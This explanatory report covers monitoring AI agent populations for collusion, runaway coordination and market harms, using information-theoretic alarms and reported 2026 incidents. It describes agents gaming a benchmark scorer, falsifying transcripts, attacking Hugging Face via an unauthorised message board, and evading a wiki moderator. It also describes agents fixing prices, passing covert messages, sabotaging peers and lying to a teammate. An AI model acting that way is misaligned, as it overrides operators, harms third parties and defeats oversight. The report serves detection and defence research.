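# Detecting harmful collective behaviour in populations of AI agents

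## Background on collective harm, information measures and alarms

An agent population is a set of AI agents that act in a shared environment, whether or not they have the same owner. Most are language models inside software that lets them plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations already use them to process documents, answer customers and write code, and a growing number interact with agents that belong to others.

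Most safety checks apply to one agent at a time. A per-agent monitor judges separately whether each agent lied, leaked data or exceeded its permissions. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and that some failures become visible only at the scale of the population. This raises the question of whether a measurement of the whole population can warn of harm before any one agent breaks a rule.

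Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the gap between agent and group in symbols. Write π₁ to π_N for the behaviour of N agents, π for their joint behaviour, and F for a test that comes out true when behaviour meets its specification. A property of the group is emergent, on their definition, when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

where ∧ means "and". The dangerous case is the one in which every agent passes and the group fails. In one of their simulated grids, two agents must reach targets on opposite sides of a bottleneck. Each agent works out its route without observing the other. The task is simple for either agent alone, but the pair performs noticeably worse, with failures that could be safety-critical in a factory or warehouse.

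### Three kinds of collective harm

Collusion means that agents coordinate for their own gain against the interests of customers, operators or overseers, whether or not they exchange messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives the example of German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. It cites a 2020 working paper which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The definition of collusion does not require intent, because it is hard to attribute an intention to collude to such simple algorithms.

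In runaway coordination, agents respond to one another in a loop that amplifies itself. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed for $24 million. Nobody was harmed, but the same kind of loop would flood a server if the agents were sending it requests instead of setting prices.

Market-level effects are harms to everyone who trades in a market, such as a collapse in prices. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues explain that agents with similar strategies that act on the same signal may all sell at once without agreeing to.

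The categories overlap. The flash crash also involved a feedback loop, and higher petrol prices are also a market-level effect. Separating the categories is still useful because hidden agreements, feedback loops and shared reactions leave different traces in the data.

### Micro states and macro variables

Suppose four sellers each post a price every morning. The micro state is the full list of what the parts are doing, here the four prices, such as (10, 10, 12, 12). A macro variable is any quantity computed from the whole list, such as the average price, which is 11 in this case. The average loses information, because (11, 11, 11, 11) and (8, 8, 14, 14) have the same average. An observer who follows only the average will notice a general rise in prices but will miss the four prices converging, which the spread between them would show.

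Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good or bad behaviour by a system's components does not always have a correspondingly good or bad effect on the system. They therefore want systemic effects assessed at the macro level, against the system's goal.

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) requires that a macro variable add no predictive power for anyone who already knows the complete micro state. The variable may still contain information about the future that no single part contains. Whether it does depends on what counts as a part. For example, if one company runs three of the four sellers, an analyst can treat them as three parts or as one, and the measured emergence may change with the choice.

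### Entropy and mutual information

The information one thing carries about another can be measured in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty in the same unit, and in simple cases it equals the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the outcome. A fair coin flip takes one question, so its entropy is 1 bit. The price set by a seller who picks among four prices with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, and a price that never changes has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

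Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one variable shrinks when the other becomes known. Suppose that two sellers each charge a high price on half of all days and a low price on the rest, and that they make the same choice on nine days out of ten. Before looking at the first seller, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the second. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. In general,

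I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables had nothing to do with each other. In the example, "both high" occurs on 45% of days, against 25% for unrelated sellers.

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it detects any form of dependence. Suppose two bidders secretly toss a coin before each tender to decide which of them will bid low. Each bidder's record looks random on its own, but either record determines the other, so the mutual information is one bit per tender.

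Mutual information does not show why two variables are related. If two honest sellers both follow the wholesale price, their prices will have a good deal of mutual information even if the sellers never communicate. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, therefore treat mutual information as the strength of the evidence that two parts are coupled, not as proof that one is sending information to the other.

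### Synergy and redundancy

With three variables something new can happen. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, illustrate it with XOR ("exclusive or"), a logic operation that indicates whether two bits differ. Toss two fair coins and write each result as 0 or 1. Four cases are equally likely:

| First bit | Second bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
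| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Learning that the first bit is 0 leaves the top two rows, one "no" and one "yes", so the answer is as uncertain as before. The first bit alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the answer, and the same is true of the second. Together, the two bits determine the answer and so provide 1 bit of information. Information that is available only from several sources taken together is called synergy.

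If two people each get a copy of the result of one coin toss, each copy carries 1 bit about the toss, and both copies together still carry only 1 bit. Redundancy is information about a target, here the toss, that each of several sources carries on its own. Eyesight involves both redundancy and synergy, as Mediano and colleagues observe. We can still see colour with either eye closed, so that information is redundant, while stereoscopic depth needs both eyes and is synergistic.

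A simple measure takes the information the whole carries and subtracts the sum of what each part carries, but this lets synergy and redundancy cancel out. The result is positive for the synergy in XOR (1 − 0 = 1) and negative for the redundancy in the copied bit (1 − 2 = −1). Griffith and Koch join the two examples into one system whose target has 2 bits of uncertainty. Each source then carries 1 bit, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0. The system has a full bit of synergy and a full bit of redundancy but gets the same score as one with neither. Partial information decomposition (PID) is meant to keep synergy and redundancy separate by splitting mutual information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The practical criterion (Ψ) takes less computation but still relies on a subtraction. It scores how well a macro variable predicts its own future beyond what the single agents predict about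 it.

Rosas and colleagues extend the XOR idea to a system that changes over time. Suppose each seller charges either a high or a low price, and whether the number of high prices is even or odd tends to stay the same from one day to the next. Prices are otherwise random. No seller's price today helps to predict any seller's price tomorrow, so a per-agent monitor would record pure noise even though the group follows a rule. The example is artificial, but it proves that a collective regularity can be entirely absent from the individual records.

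Harmful groups need not be synergistic. Traders who all sell on the same signal resemble the copied bit much more than XOR. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that perfectly synchronised or cloned components can supply only redundant information. An alarm based only on synergy could therefore miss such a sell-off.

### How to score an alarm

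Setting a threshold on any of these quantities turns it into an alarm. The counts below are invented and describe a monitor that gives each of 110 episodes a high, middle or low reading.

| Reading | Harmful episodes | Harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 9 |
| Low | 1 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes that raise an alarm, and recall is the share of harmful episodes that do. If only a high reading triggers the alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1% and recall is 60%. If a middle reading also triggers it, the false-alarm rate rises to 10% and recall rises to 90%.

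AUROC describes the monitor without reference to a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful episode scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The table yields 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless episode. The harmful episode scores higher in 925.5 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.93. Although this is high, the monitor misses four in ten harmful episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) fixes the tolerable false-alarm rate first, usually at 1%, and reports recall at that rate.

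Lead time is the time between an alarm and the harm it warns of. If two of the six high readings in the table came only after prices had risen, they would still count towards recall, but only four of the ten harmful episodes would have had a warning beforehand. In an experiment by Mohsin and Rahman, groups of three to eight language-model agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted, while a hidden subgroup pushed for the option that the evidence did not support. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

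The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless episodes are counted. A monitor tested only on groups with nothing to discuss in private will have a misleadingly low rate. Mohsin and Rahman include agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons and agents that are told to collude but refuse.

### What a monitor can observe

Outcomes are the easiest data to get. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how regulators of wholesale electricity markets already run statistical screens on bids and prices, looking for signs such as prices that bunch together. Actions are what each agent does, such as bidding, placing an order or calling a tool. Any measure that compares the whole population with its individual agents needs data on actions, because an average price alone is not enough to work out what each agent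 did.

Messages can reveal less than they seem to, because agents can hide things in them or say nothing. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4, now an old language model, passed covert messages undetected 26% of the time. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote.

That leaves model internals, the numbers a model computes as it produces text. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses one probe per agent and combines the scores into a judgement on the group. This method requires access to the internals of every model, which an outside regulator usually doesn't have.

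### Four positions

Supporters of emergence measures hold that synergy and related quantities can serve as a general alarm that works without a predefined list of harms. Supporters of early-warning signals expect changes in simpler statistics, such as rising variance, before a population tips into another state. A third camp wants detectors built for collusion, including probes like those of Rose and colleagues. A fourth would watch market indicators such as prices, margins and bids, with which competition authorities have long experience.

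The camps disagree first about whether anyone can calculate the chosen quantity for thousands of agents from the records available. They also disagree about false alarms, since useful teamwork is also coordination. Idowu and colleagues list the line between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion among the open problems. A related dispute concerns the link between emergence and harm. Riedl and Rosas offer synergy as a test of whether a group's behaviour is emergent, but showing that the behaviour is dangerous takes a further argument. The camps also differ over lead time, because once a margin has risen, harm is already under way. Finally, they disagree about who could run the monitoring. Reid and colleagues describe information-theoretic measures as a topic of active research, and find that the infrastructure does not yet exist to apply them in open environments, where agents with unrelated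 owners meet under no central authority.

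## What groups of AI agents have done so far

The best-documented cases of harmful collective behaviour by language-model agents date from 2026. Two are real incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The others come from experiments in which Anthropic, and a team based mainly at the University of Notre Dame, put small groups of agents into markets, queues and joint projects. A detector would have to catch cases like these, and its chances of doing so depend on what each agent did, what trace the group left and who could see it.

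### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and use a security flaw in a given program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an evaluation organisation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

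Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. The benchmark's developers had not intended this, but they estimate that 30–40% of the target programs have no solution of the prescribed kind. Agents stuck on such a task tried to trick the automatic scorer, and some of them found the board while looking for a way to do it. The first message on the board, posted on 8 July, was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

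The agents soon divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents used signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another. Some accepted that they would probably fail their own task in order to run an experiment that would help the others. Much of this effort was based on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had not implemented any such check.

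The attack grew out of the same project, because agents hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's data. On 11 July, after one agent reported a first success, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

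All this left a great deal of evidence, including the rate of messages and the sudden turn of hundreds of agents towards one target. It was hard to analyse, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case that METR found was a small test.

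In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first improvised message board to May and describes several early occasions on which people at the company noticed part of what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents going online without permission | The report mentions no wider response |
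| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents with a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought down a shared internal system | Staff took the system offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
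| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI explained in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The responders knew about a message board by 27 June but did not recognise it as a sign that a group was at work. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance in early July.

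Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these tests. The tests therefore do not show that monitors of single agents failed. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to recruit, which might also explain the lack of evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Anderson still thinks the group made its members behave worse, since some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

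After the incident, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on a set of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. The break-in is therefore weak evidence that per-agent monitors cannot cope with groups, because no such monitor was running at the time. However, per-agent monitors would not have reported that the activity spread from a minority of the agents to nearly all of them within a day.

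### The German wiki

Some weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another population of agents took over part of DseWiki, a public German-language programming wiki that had fallen largely dormant. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, disclosed this on 4 September 2026. According to the summary in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), agents posted there about 18,000 times in roughly six weeks, under more than 3,700 names. There may have been fewer agents than names, since one agent could use several.

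The agents were answering research questions in timed rounds. TechSpot reported that they posted their answers on the wiki, which let agents that received the same questions later respond almost at once instead of doing the research. In one case, an agent neglected its own task to pass information to another that had fallen behind. A typical post was therefore a scrap of data or a request for a status update, which would have looked odd on a programming wiki but hardly dangerous.

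Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. On 2 June a volunteer moderator noticed them and started to clean up what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. Three days into the surge, agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The moderator had to restore the front page at least nine times. Posting stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

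The first person to notice the agents was a volunteer who had no reason to expect them and no access to their instructions. Three months passed between the first clean-up and the public explanation. The Nightingale researchers found the wiki only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted them to search the web for other traces of agents. They attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents based on the names the agents used and visits from the company's internet addresses, among other evidence. According to Willison, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public. OpenAI disputed one outside expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

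Nobody knows how many other sites agents used in this way. A week later the Nightingale group had credible reports of agent activity on 23 more sites, according to a second Reuters story carried by Euronext. The man who hosts six of the affected wikis said OpenAI had not contacted him.

The evidence in this case was split between organisations. Each site owner could see edits but not the tasks behind them, while OpenAI, which did not own the sites, could see the tasks. However, wikis keep their page histories, and the researchers published a dataset of 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages. Anyone can test it for signs of coordination, as Murtuza has done. The corresponding records from the Hugging Face incident remain with OpenAI.

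### Anthropic's experiments

In both incidents the agents wrote to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes groups of agents that did damage without messaging each other.

In one experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers of the same product post prices and customers buy from the cheapest. The agents all had the same wholesale costs, and each sought its own profit. In theory, undercutting should push the price down almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

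Anyone who can read the messages will find plain evidence in the version with a private channel, but the silent version leaves only the prices. Equal prices are ambiguous because sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price under fierce competition, though a lower one. An observer therefore also needs to know the costs. Anthropic set the costs itself but does not report how far above them the matched prices settled.

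Another group had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. No agent was trying to harm the others. A simple count of requests would have revealed the problem, but only after the flood had begun. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing might prevent such failures. Agents used a shared forum for misconduct at Hugging Face, but an alarm that treated all communication between agents as suspicious would discourage this possible remedy.

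The flood is an extreme example of how agents that run on the same model and face the same situation often make the same choice, even when they have many alternatives. In a project to build a computer game, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These duplicate names are harmless, but the same tendency can do harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but all do better if they cooperate, the agents adopted the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their rewards.

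These groups would score high on redundancy even though their agents never agreed on anything, as with the copied coin toss. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

Another experiment fits Altmann and colleagues' definition, in which every agent passes a test but the group fails it. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model did so in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in 17–36%. This is one of the better-measured results, with 400 episodes per model, whereas some of the others, including the flooded queue, are accounts of single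 runs.

Agents in a group can also sabotage each other. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. In nearly all runs with Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce, whereas in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it ended by force or not at all. All three instructions were legitimate, but the agents carrying them out did things that any per-agent monitor should flag.

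Anthropic also describes a useful group. It asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum to coordinate on. The agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and, in the run with the Mythos Preview model, found 266 flaws. Unlike the group that attacked Hugging Face, these agents had been asked to do what they did, but from the outside the two groups would have looked rather similar. Both had a message board, a division of labour and a great deal of talk about security flaws.

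### How often groups go wrong in controlled tests

Anthropic shows that these failures can happen, but mostly not how often they do. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure their frequency in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They built 15 scenarios with fixed rules and defined failure in advance for each.

Huang and colleagues ran a pricing scenario with three sellers, each with a unit cost of 10. The sellers traded for ten rounds and could broadcast a short message in each round. No prompt mentioned coordination. A run counted as collusive if prices drifted upwards or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. With basic instructions, this happened in one run out of five. When the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, it happened in none of five, and when the prompt added a patient, reward-seeking personality, it happened in three of five.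 The researchers suspect that an agent's personality and abilities make collusion more likely, but with only five runs of each version, chance could easily produce such differences. Sellers colluded in only four of the fifteen runs, whereas those in Anthropic's game colluded almost immediately, so the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

In another scenario, three agents each needed ten hours on a single processor, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials the first agent, A, used this power, always to move C rather than B. In one log it described the move as creating an ally. C returned the favour in four trials. When such moves were free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours between them, and B could not finish its job. When a move carried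 a fee of $80, the alliance was short-lived.

All of these moves were allowed. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, which A gave in its reasoning. B was already next in line, so promoting it would have changed nothing. The remaining evidence is the order in which the agents used the processor (A, C, A, C), and someone would have to compare it with a fair queue to see that anything was wrong.

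In a third scenario, a project could fail without any alliance between agents. It had three compulsory steps, and each of three agents could claim one. When two of the steps paid very little for the time they took, the project failed in all three runs. The agents knew that an unclaimed step meant failure, but they put off claiming the badly paid ones in the hope that another agent would.

The highest rate came from an agent that lied to its teammate. The agent could see the whole map of an area and had to report the value of certain squares to the teammate, which could not check them. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false, with false reports in all eight runs. It most often swapped the values 1 and 2, which steered the teammate towards the poorer squares and left the better ones for itself. Huang and colleagues count this among the risks of groups, but a per-agent monitor with access to the map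 could have detected it at the first false report.

The conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes in its abstract that existing safeguards on single agents cannot prevent these failures on their own. The four scenarios above support this only indirectly, because they vary the prompts, fees and pay but include no per-agent monitor that could have failed. The experimenters also knew which harm to look for before the agents started, which an operator would not.

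### Which cases began with individual misconduct

The transcripts from Hugging Face show that individual agents were trying to deceive the scorer before they found the board. In the cases of the lying agent with the map and the saboteurs in the translation experiment, a single agent's record also contains something plainly wrong. The same is true of the sellers with the private channel, provided that the monitor can read it, because even one message offering to fix prices is incriminating.

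For OpenAI, each post on the wiki was already a breach, because the agents' environment was supposed to prevent them from writing to the open web. The wiki's moderator did not know about that restriction, so a single post looked like spam at worst. The telling signs for the moderator were the number of posts and how quickly deleted pages came back.

In the remaining cases, no single act looked wrong. A seller may match a price on a public list, and an agent may pick an obvious name for its branch or leave a badly paid job to others. The agents in the groups that chose the wrong candidate would have chosen correctly with all the facts. Asking for a slot 30 times a second is greedy, but it might have caused no trouble if only one agent had done it. The queue alliance almost belongs with these cases, although A's remark about an ally would give some evidence to a monitor reading its reasoning.

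For language-model agents, the evidence that a population can do harm while every member looks acceptable comes only from experiments so far. In both real incidents, agents individually overstepped their limits. This difference may partly reflect how people discover incidents, since a break-in or a vandalised front page attracts more attention than a price that is slightly too high. The real incidents support watching the population for a different reason, which is that it might have raised the alarm sooner, but that depends on the order of events.

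## The case for emergence measures as a general alarm

An operator who wants early warning of a dangerous group of agents rarely knows what the danger will be. OpenAI's staff, for instance, knew of the agents' message board weeks before they understood what it meant. An analyst could use emergence measures to test whether a set of agents has begun to behave as a group at all, which doesn't require knowing what offence to look for.

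Emergence measures are appealing for monitoring because they need only behaviour logs (records of what each agent did and when, such as prices posted, requests sent or pages edited). They require no access to the models and no list of forbidden acts. In principle, they can also detect a group following a rule that leaves no trace in any one agent's record, which no per-agent monitor can catch.

### From a theory of emergence to a safety tool

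Rosas and colleagues developed the theory for any system that scientists can measure repeatedly and tried it on simulated birds and on the brain activity of a macaque. Riedl (2025) applied it to groups of AI agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, to find out when a group is just a collection of agents and when it is an integrated whole.

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI research in general should adopt the method. They argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for so many different things that nobody can compare the claims or properly dispute them. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to its task. This makes a claim of emergence falsifiable, because an analyst can look for that information and fail to find it.

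They apply this standard to groups of agents, to people working with AI, and to the inside of a single language model. Inside the model, the parts are attention heads, which combine information from different places in a text. Disabling the heads with the most synergy harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones. The same calculation works whatever the parts are, which is part of the case for using it as a general alarm.

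One objection is that plain mutual information is simpler and might work just as well. Riedl and Rosas agree that simpler measures are useful, but reply that they lump redundancy and synergy together. The difference could matter to an operator, because agents that all copy one signal (redundancy) and agents that have divided up a job (synergy) may be equally tightly coupled but call for different responses.

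None of these works proposes a safety alarm. Riedl treats synergy as something designers should want and offers advice on building productive teams, so the reading that would alarm an operator is one Riedl wants to help designers produce. The extension to safety comes mainly from funders. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, lists the papers by Riedl and by Rose and colleagues as examples of work on detecting undesirable or unanticipated coordination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* asks for definitions of collective agency that researchers can apply in realistic settings, because several existing proposals (it does not name Riedl's among them) need infeasibly many observations or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply.

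### Splitting information into four parts

Let X₁ and X₂ be the current actions of two agents, and let Y be a target that an analyst wants to predict, such as tomorrow's average price. PID, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that the two actions carry about the target into a redundant part (Red), a synergistic part (Syn) and a unique part for each action (Un₁ and Un₂), which the other action lacks. The four parts fit together as follows:

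I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

An analyst can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the three equations contain four unknowns, so data alone can't determine them. Someone has to define one of the unknowns, and the equations then give the other three. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and Riedl and Rosas concede that none is best for every purpose, partly because some of the properties people want from a definition contradict one another.

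A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

Red = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

With this definition, the equations give

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) },

so synergy is whatever the pair reveals beyond the better-informed of the two agents. The table applies the formula to four small systems, with all amounts in bits. The first three are the XOR example, the copied coin toss, and Griffith and Koch's combination of the two. In the fourth, two agents that have nothing to do with each other each repeat their own previous action, and the target is the pair of actions they take next.

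| System | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Red | Un₁ and Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR and copied toss together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated creatures of habit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

PID with MMI gets the first three rows right but the last one wrong by any ordinary understanding. Each agent reveals only its own next action, so both bits should count as unique, but MMI reports one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy between agents that have never interacted. Riedl and Rosas point out the underlying flaw, that MMI can find redundancy between unrelated sources, and advise researchers to test their software on a case of purely unique information before trusting it.

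Riedl's main analysis uses Williams and Beer's original definition, which compares the two sources separately for each value of the target, and keeps MMI as a check. The original definition gives the same wrong answer for the two creatures of habit. Riedl also calls MMI the more cautious option for estimating synergy because it tends to overstate redundancy, but the equations imply that overstating redundancy also overstates synergy. If the three measured quantities stay fixed, an extra bit of redundancy removes a bit from each unique part, so synergy must rise by a bit to keep the total the same.

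### Three tests of emergence

The theory also measures how well the present predicts the future. In the formulas below, X stands for the actions of all the agents in one round, Xₖ for the action of agent k, and V for a macro variable calculated from X. A prime marks the same quantity a fixed number of rounds later.

**Emergence capacity** is the synergy that two agents' present actions have about their joint future:

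Syn(Xᵢ, Xⱼ ; (Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′)) > 0

The analyst calculates this for every pair and takes the median as the group's score. The test rests on a proof by Rosas and colleagues that a system can have an emergent macro variable if and only if its parts have synergy about the future. An analyst can therefore test for emergence without guessing which macro variable to track. However, the theorem applies to the whole system, and using pairs is a shortcut. In the earlier example of four sellers who keep the number of high prices odd or even, no pair of sellers carries any information about its own future, so the shortcut gives a score of zero.

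**The unique-information criterion** starts from a particular macro variable and follows the definition of emergence most closely:

Un(V ; X′ | X) > 0

This means V predicts something about the group's future that no single agent's present action predicts. An analyst can make the test stricter by comparing V with every set of up to k agents. If V passes with k = 3, no three agents' logs contain the information, so the pattern must involve at least four. But the calculation requires the joint statistics of all the agents, and Riedl did not attempt it.

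**The practical criterion** avoids this by subtracting what each agent predicts on its own:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ;V′)

A positive Ψ guarantees that V is emergent under any definition of redundancy. Rosas and colleagues calculated Ψ for a grid of 225 cells in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch cells on and off and produce patterns that travel across the grid. When V was defined as the types of pattern present, Ψ was 0.58.

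A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts information shared by several agents once for each of them. For example, Rosas and colleagues simulated ten birds, using the centre of the flock as V and varying how strongly the birds avoided one another. With moderate avoidance, flocks formed and dissolved, and Ψ was positive. With strong avoidance, no flock formed, and Ψ was negative. With no avoidance, the birds circled a steady centre in the most orderly flock of the three. Ψ was still negative, because each bird's position predicted where the centre would be.

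Rosas and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which a group can be emergent. In downward causation, the state of the group predicts what a particular agent will do. For example, whether the number of high prices today is odd or even might determine seller 1's price tomorrow, while the other sellers set theirs at random. An investigator would then naturally start with seller 1. In causal decoupling, the state of the group predicts only the later state of the group, so an alarm could be correct without showing which agent to investigate.

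Emergence capacity comes closest to an alarm that needs no list of harms. For the other two tests, someone must choose V, which takes some idea of what the group might be doing. All three also depend on what counts as a part and on how far ahead the analyst tries to predict. Riedl and Rosas say that the theory does not determine these choices, and they want researchers to report at least one alternative for each. Someone would have to fix these settings before an automatic alarm could run.

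### A worked example of the practical criterion

Two agents each choose 0 or 1 in every round. In odd-numbered rounds their choices differ, and in even-numbered rounds they match. Apart from this, the choices are random. A log might begin like this:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | no |

Let V be the answer in the last column and V′ the same answer one round later. Over a long log, the answer is "yes" half the time, so an observer who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next answer. Knowing the current answer removes all of that uncertainty because the answers alternate, so the mutual information I(V;V′) is 1 bit.

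Agent A chooses 0 and 1 equally often in both kinds of round, so its present choice gives no clue to whether the agents will differ next time, and I(A;V′) = 0. The same is true of agent B. The result is

Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 bit,

the highest value possible for a yes-or-no macro variable.

Now suppose ten agents all choose 0 in one round, all choose 1 in the next, and keep alternating. Their common choice again predicts itself perfectly, but so does each agent's own choice, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. Any observer would call these agents coordinated, but the practical criterion gives them a lower score than ten agents acting at random, who would score 0.

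### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl tested groups of agents on a game that requires them to coordinate without communicating. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not know how many others are in the group.

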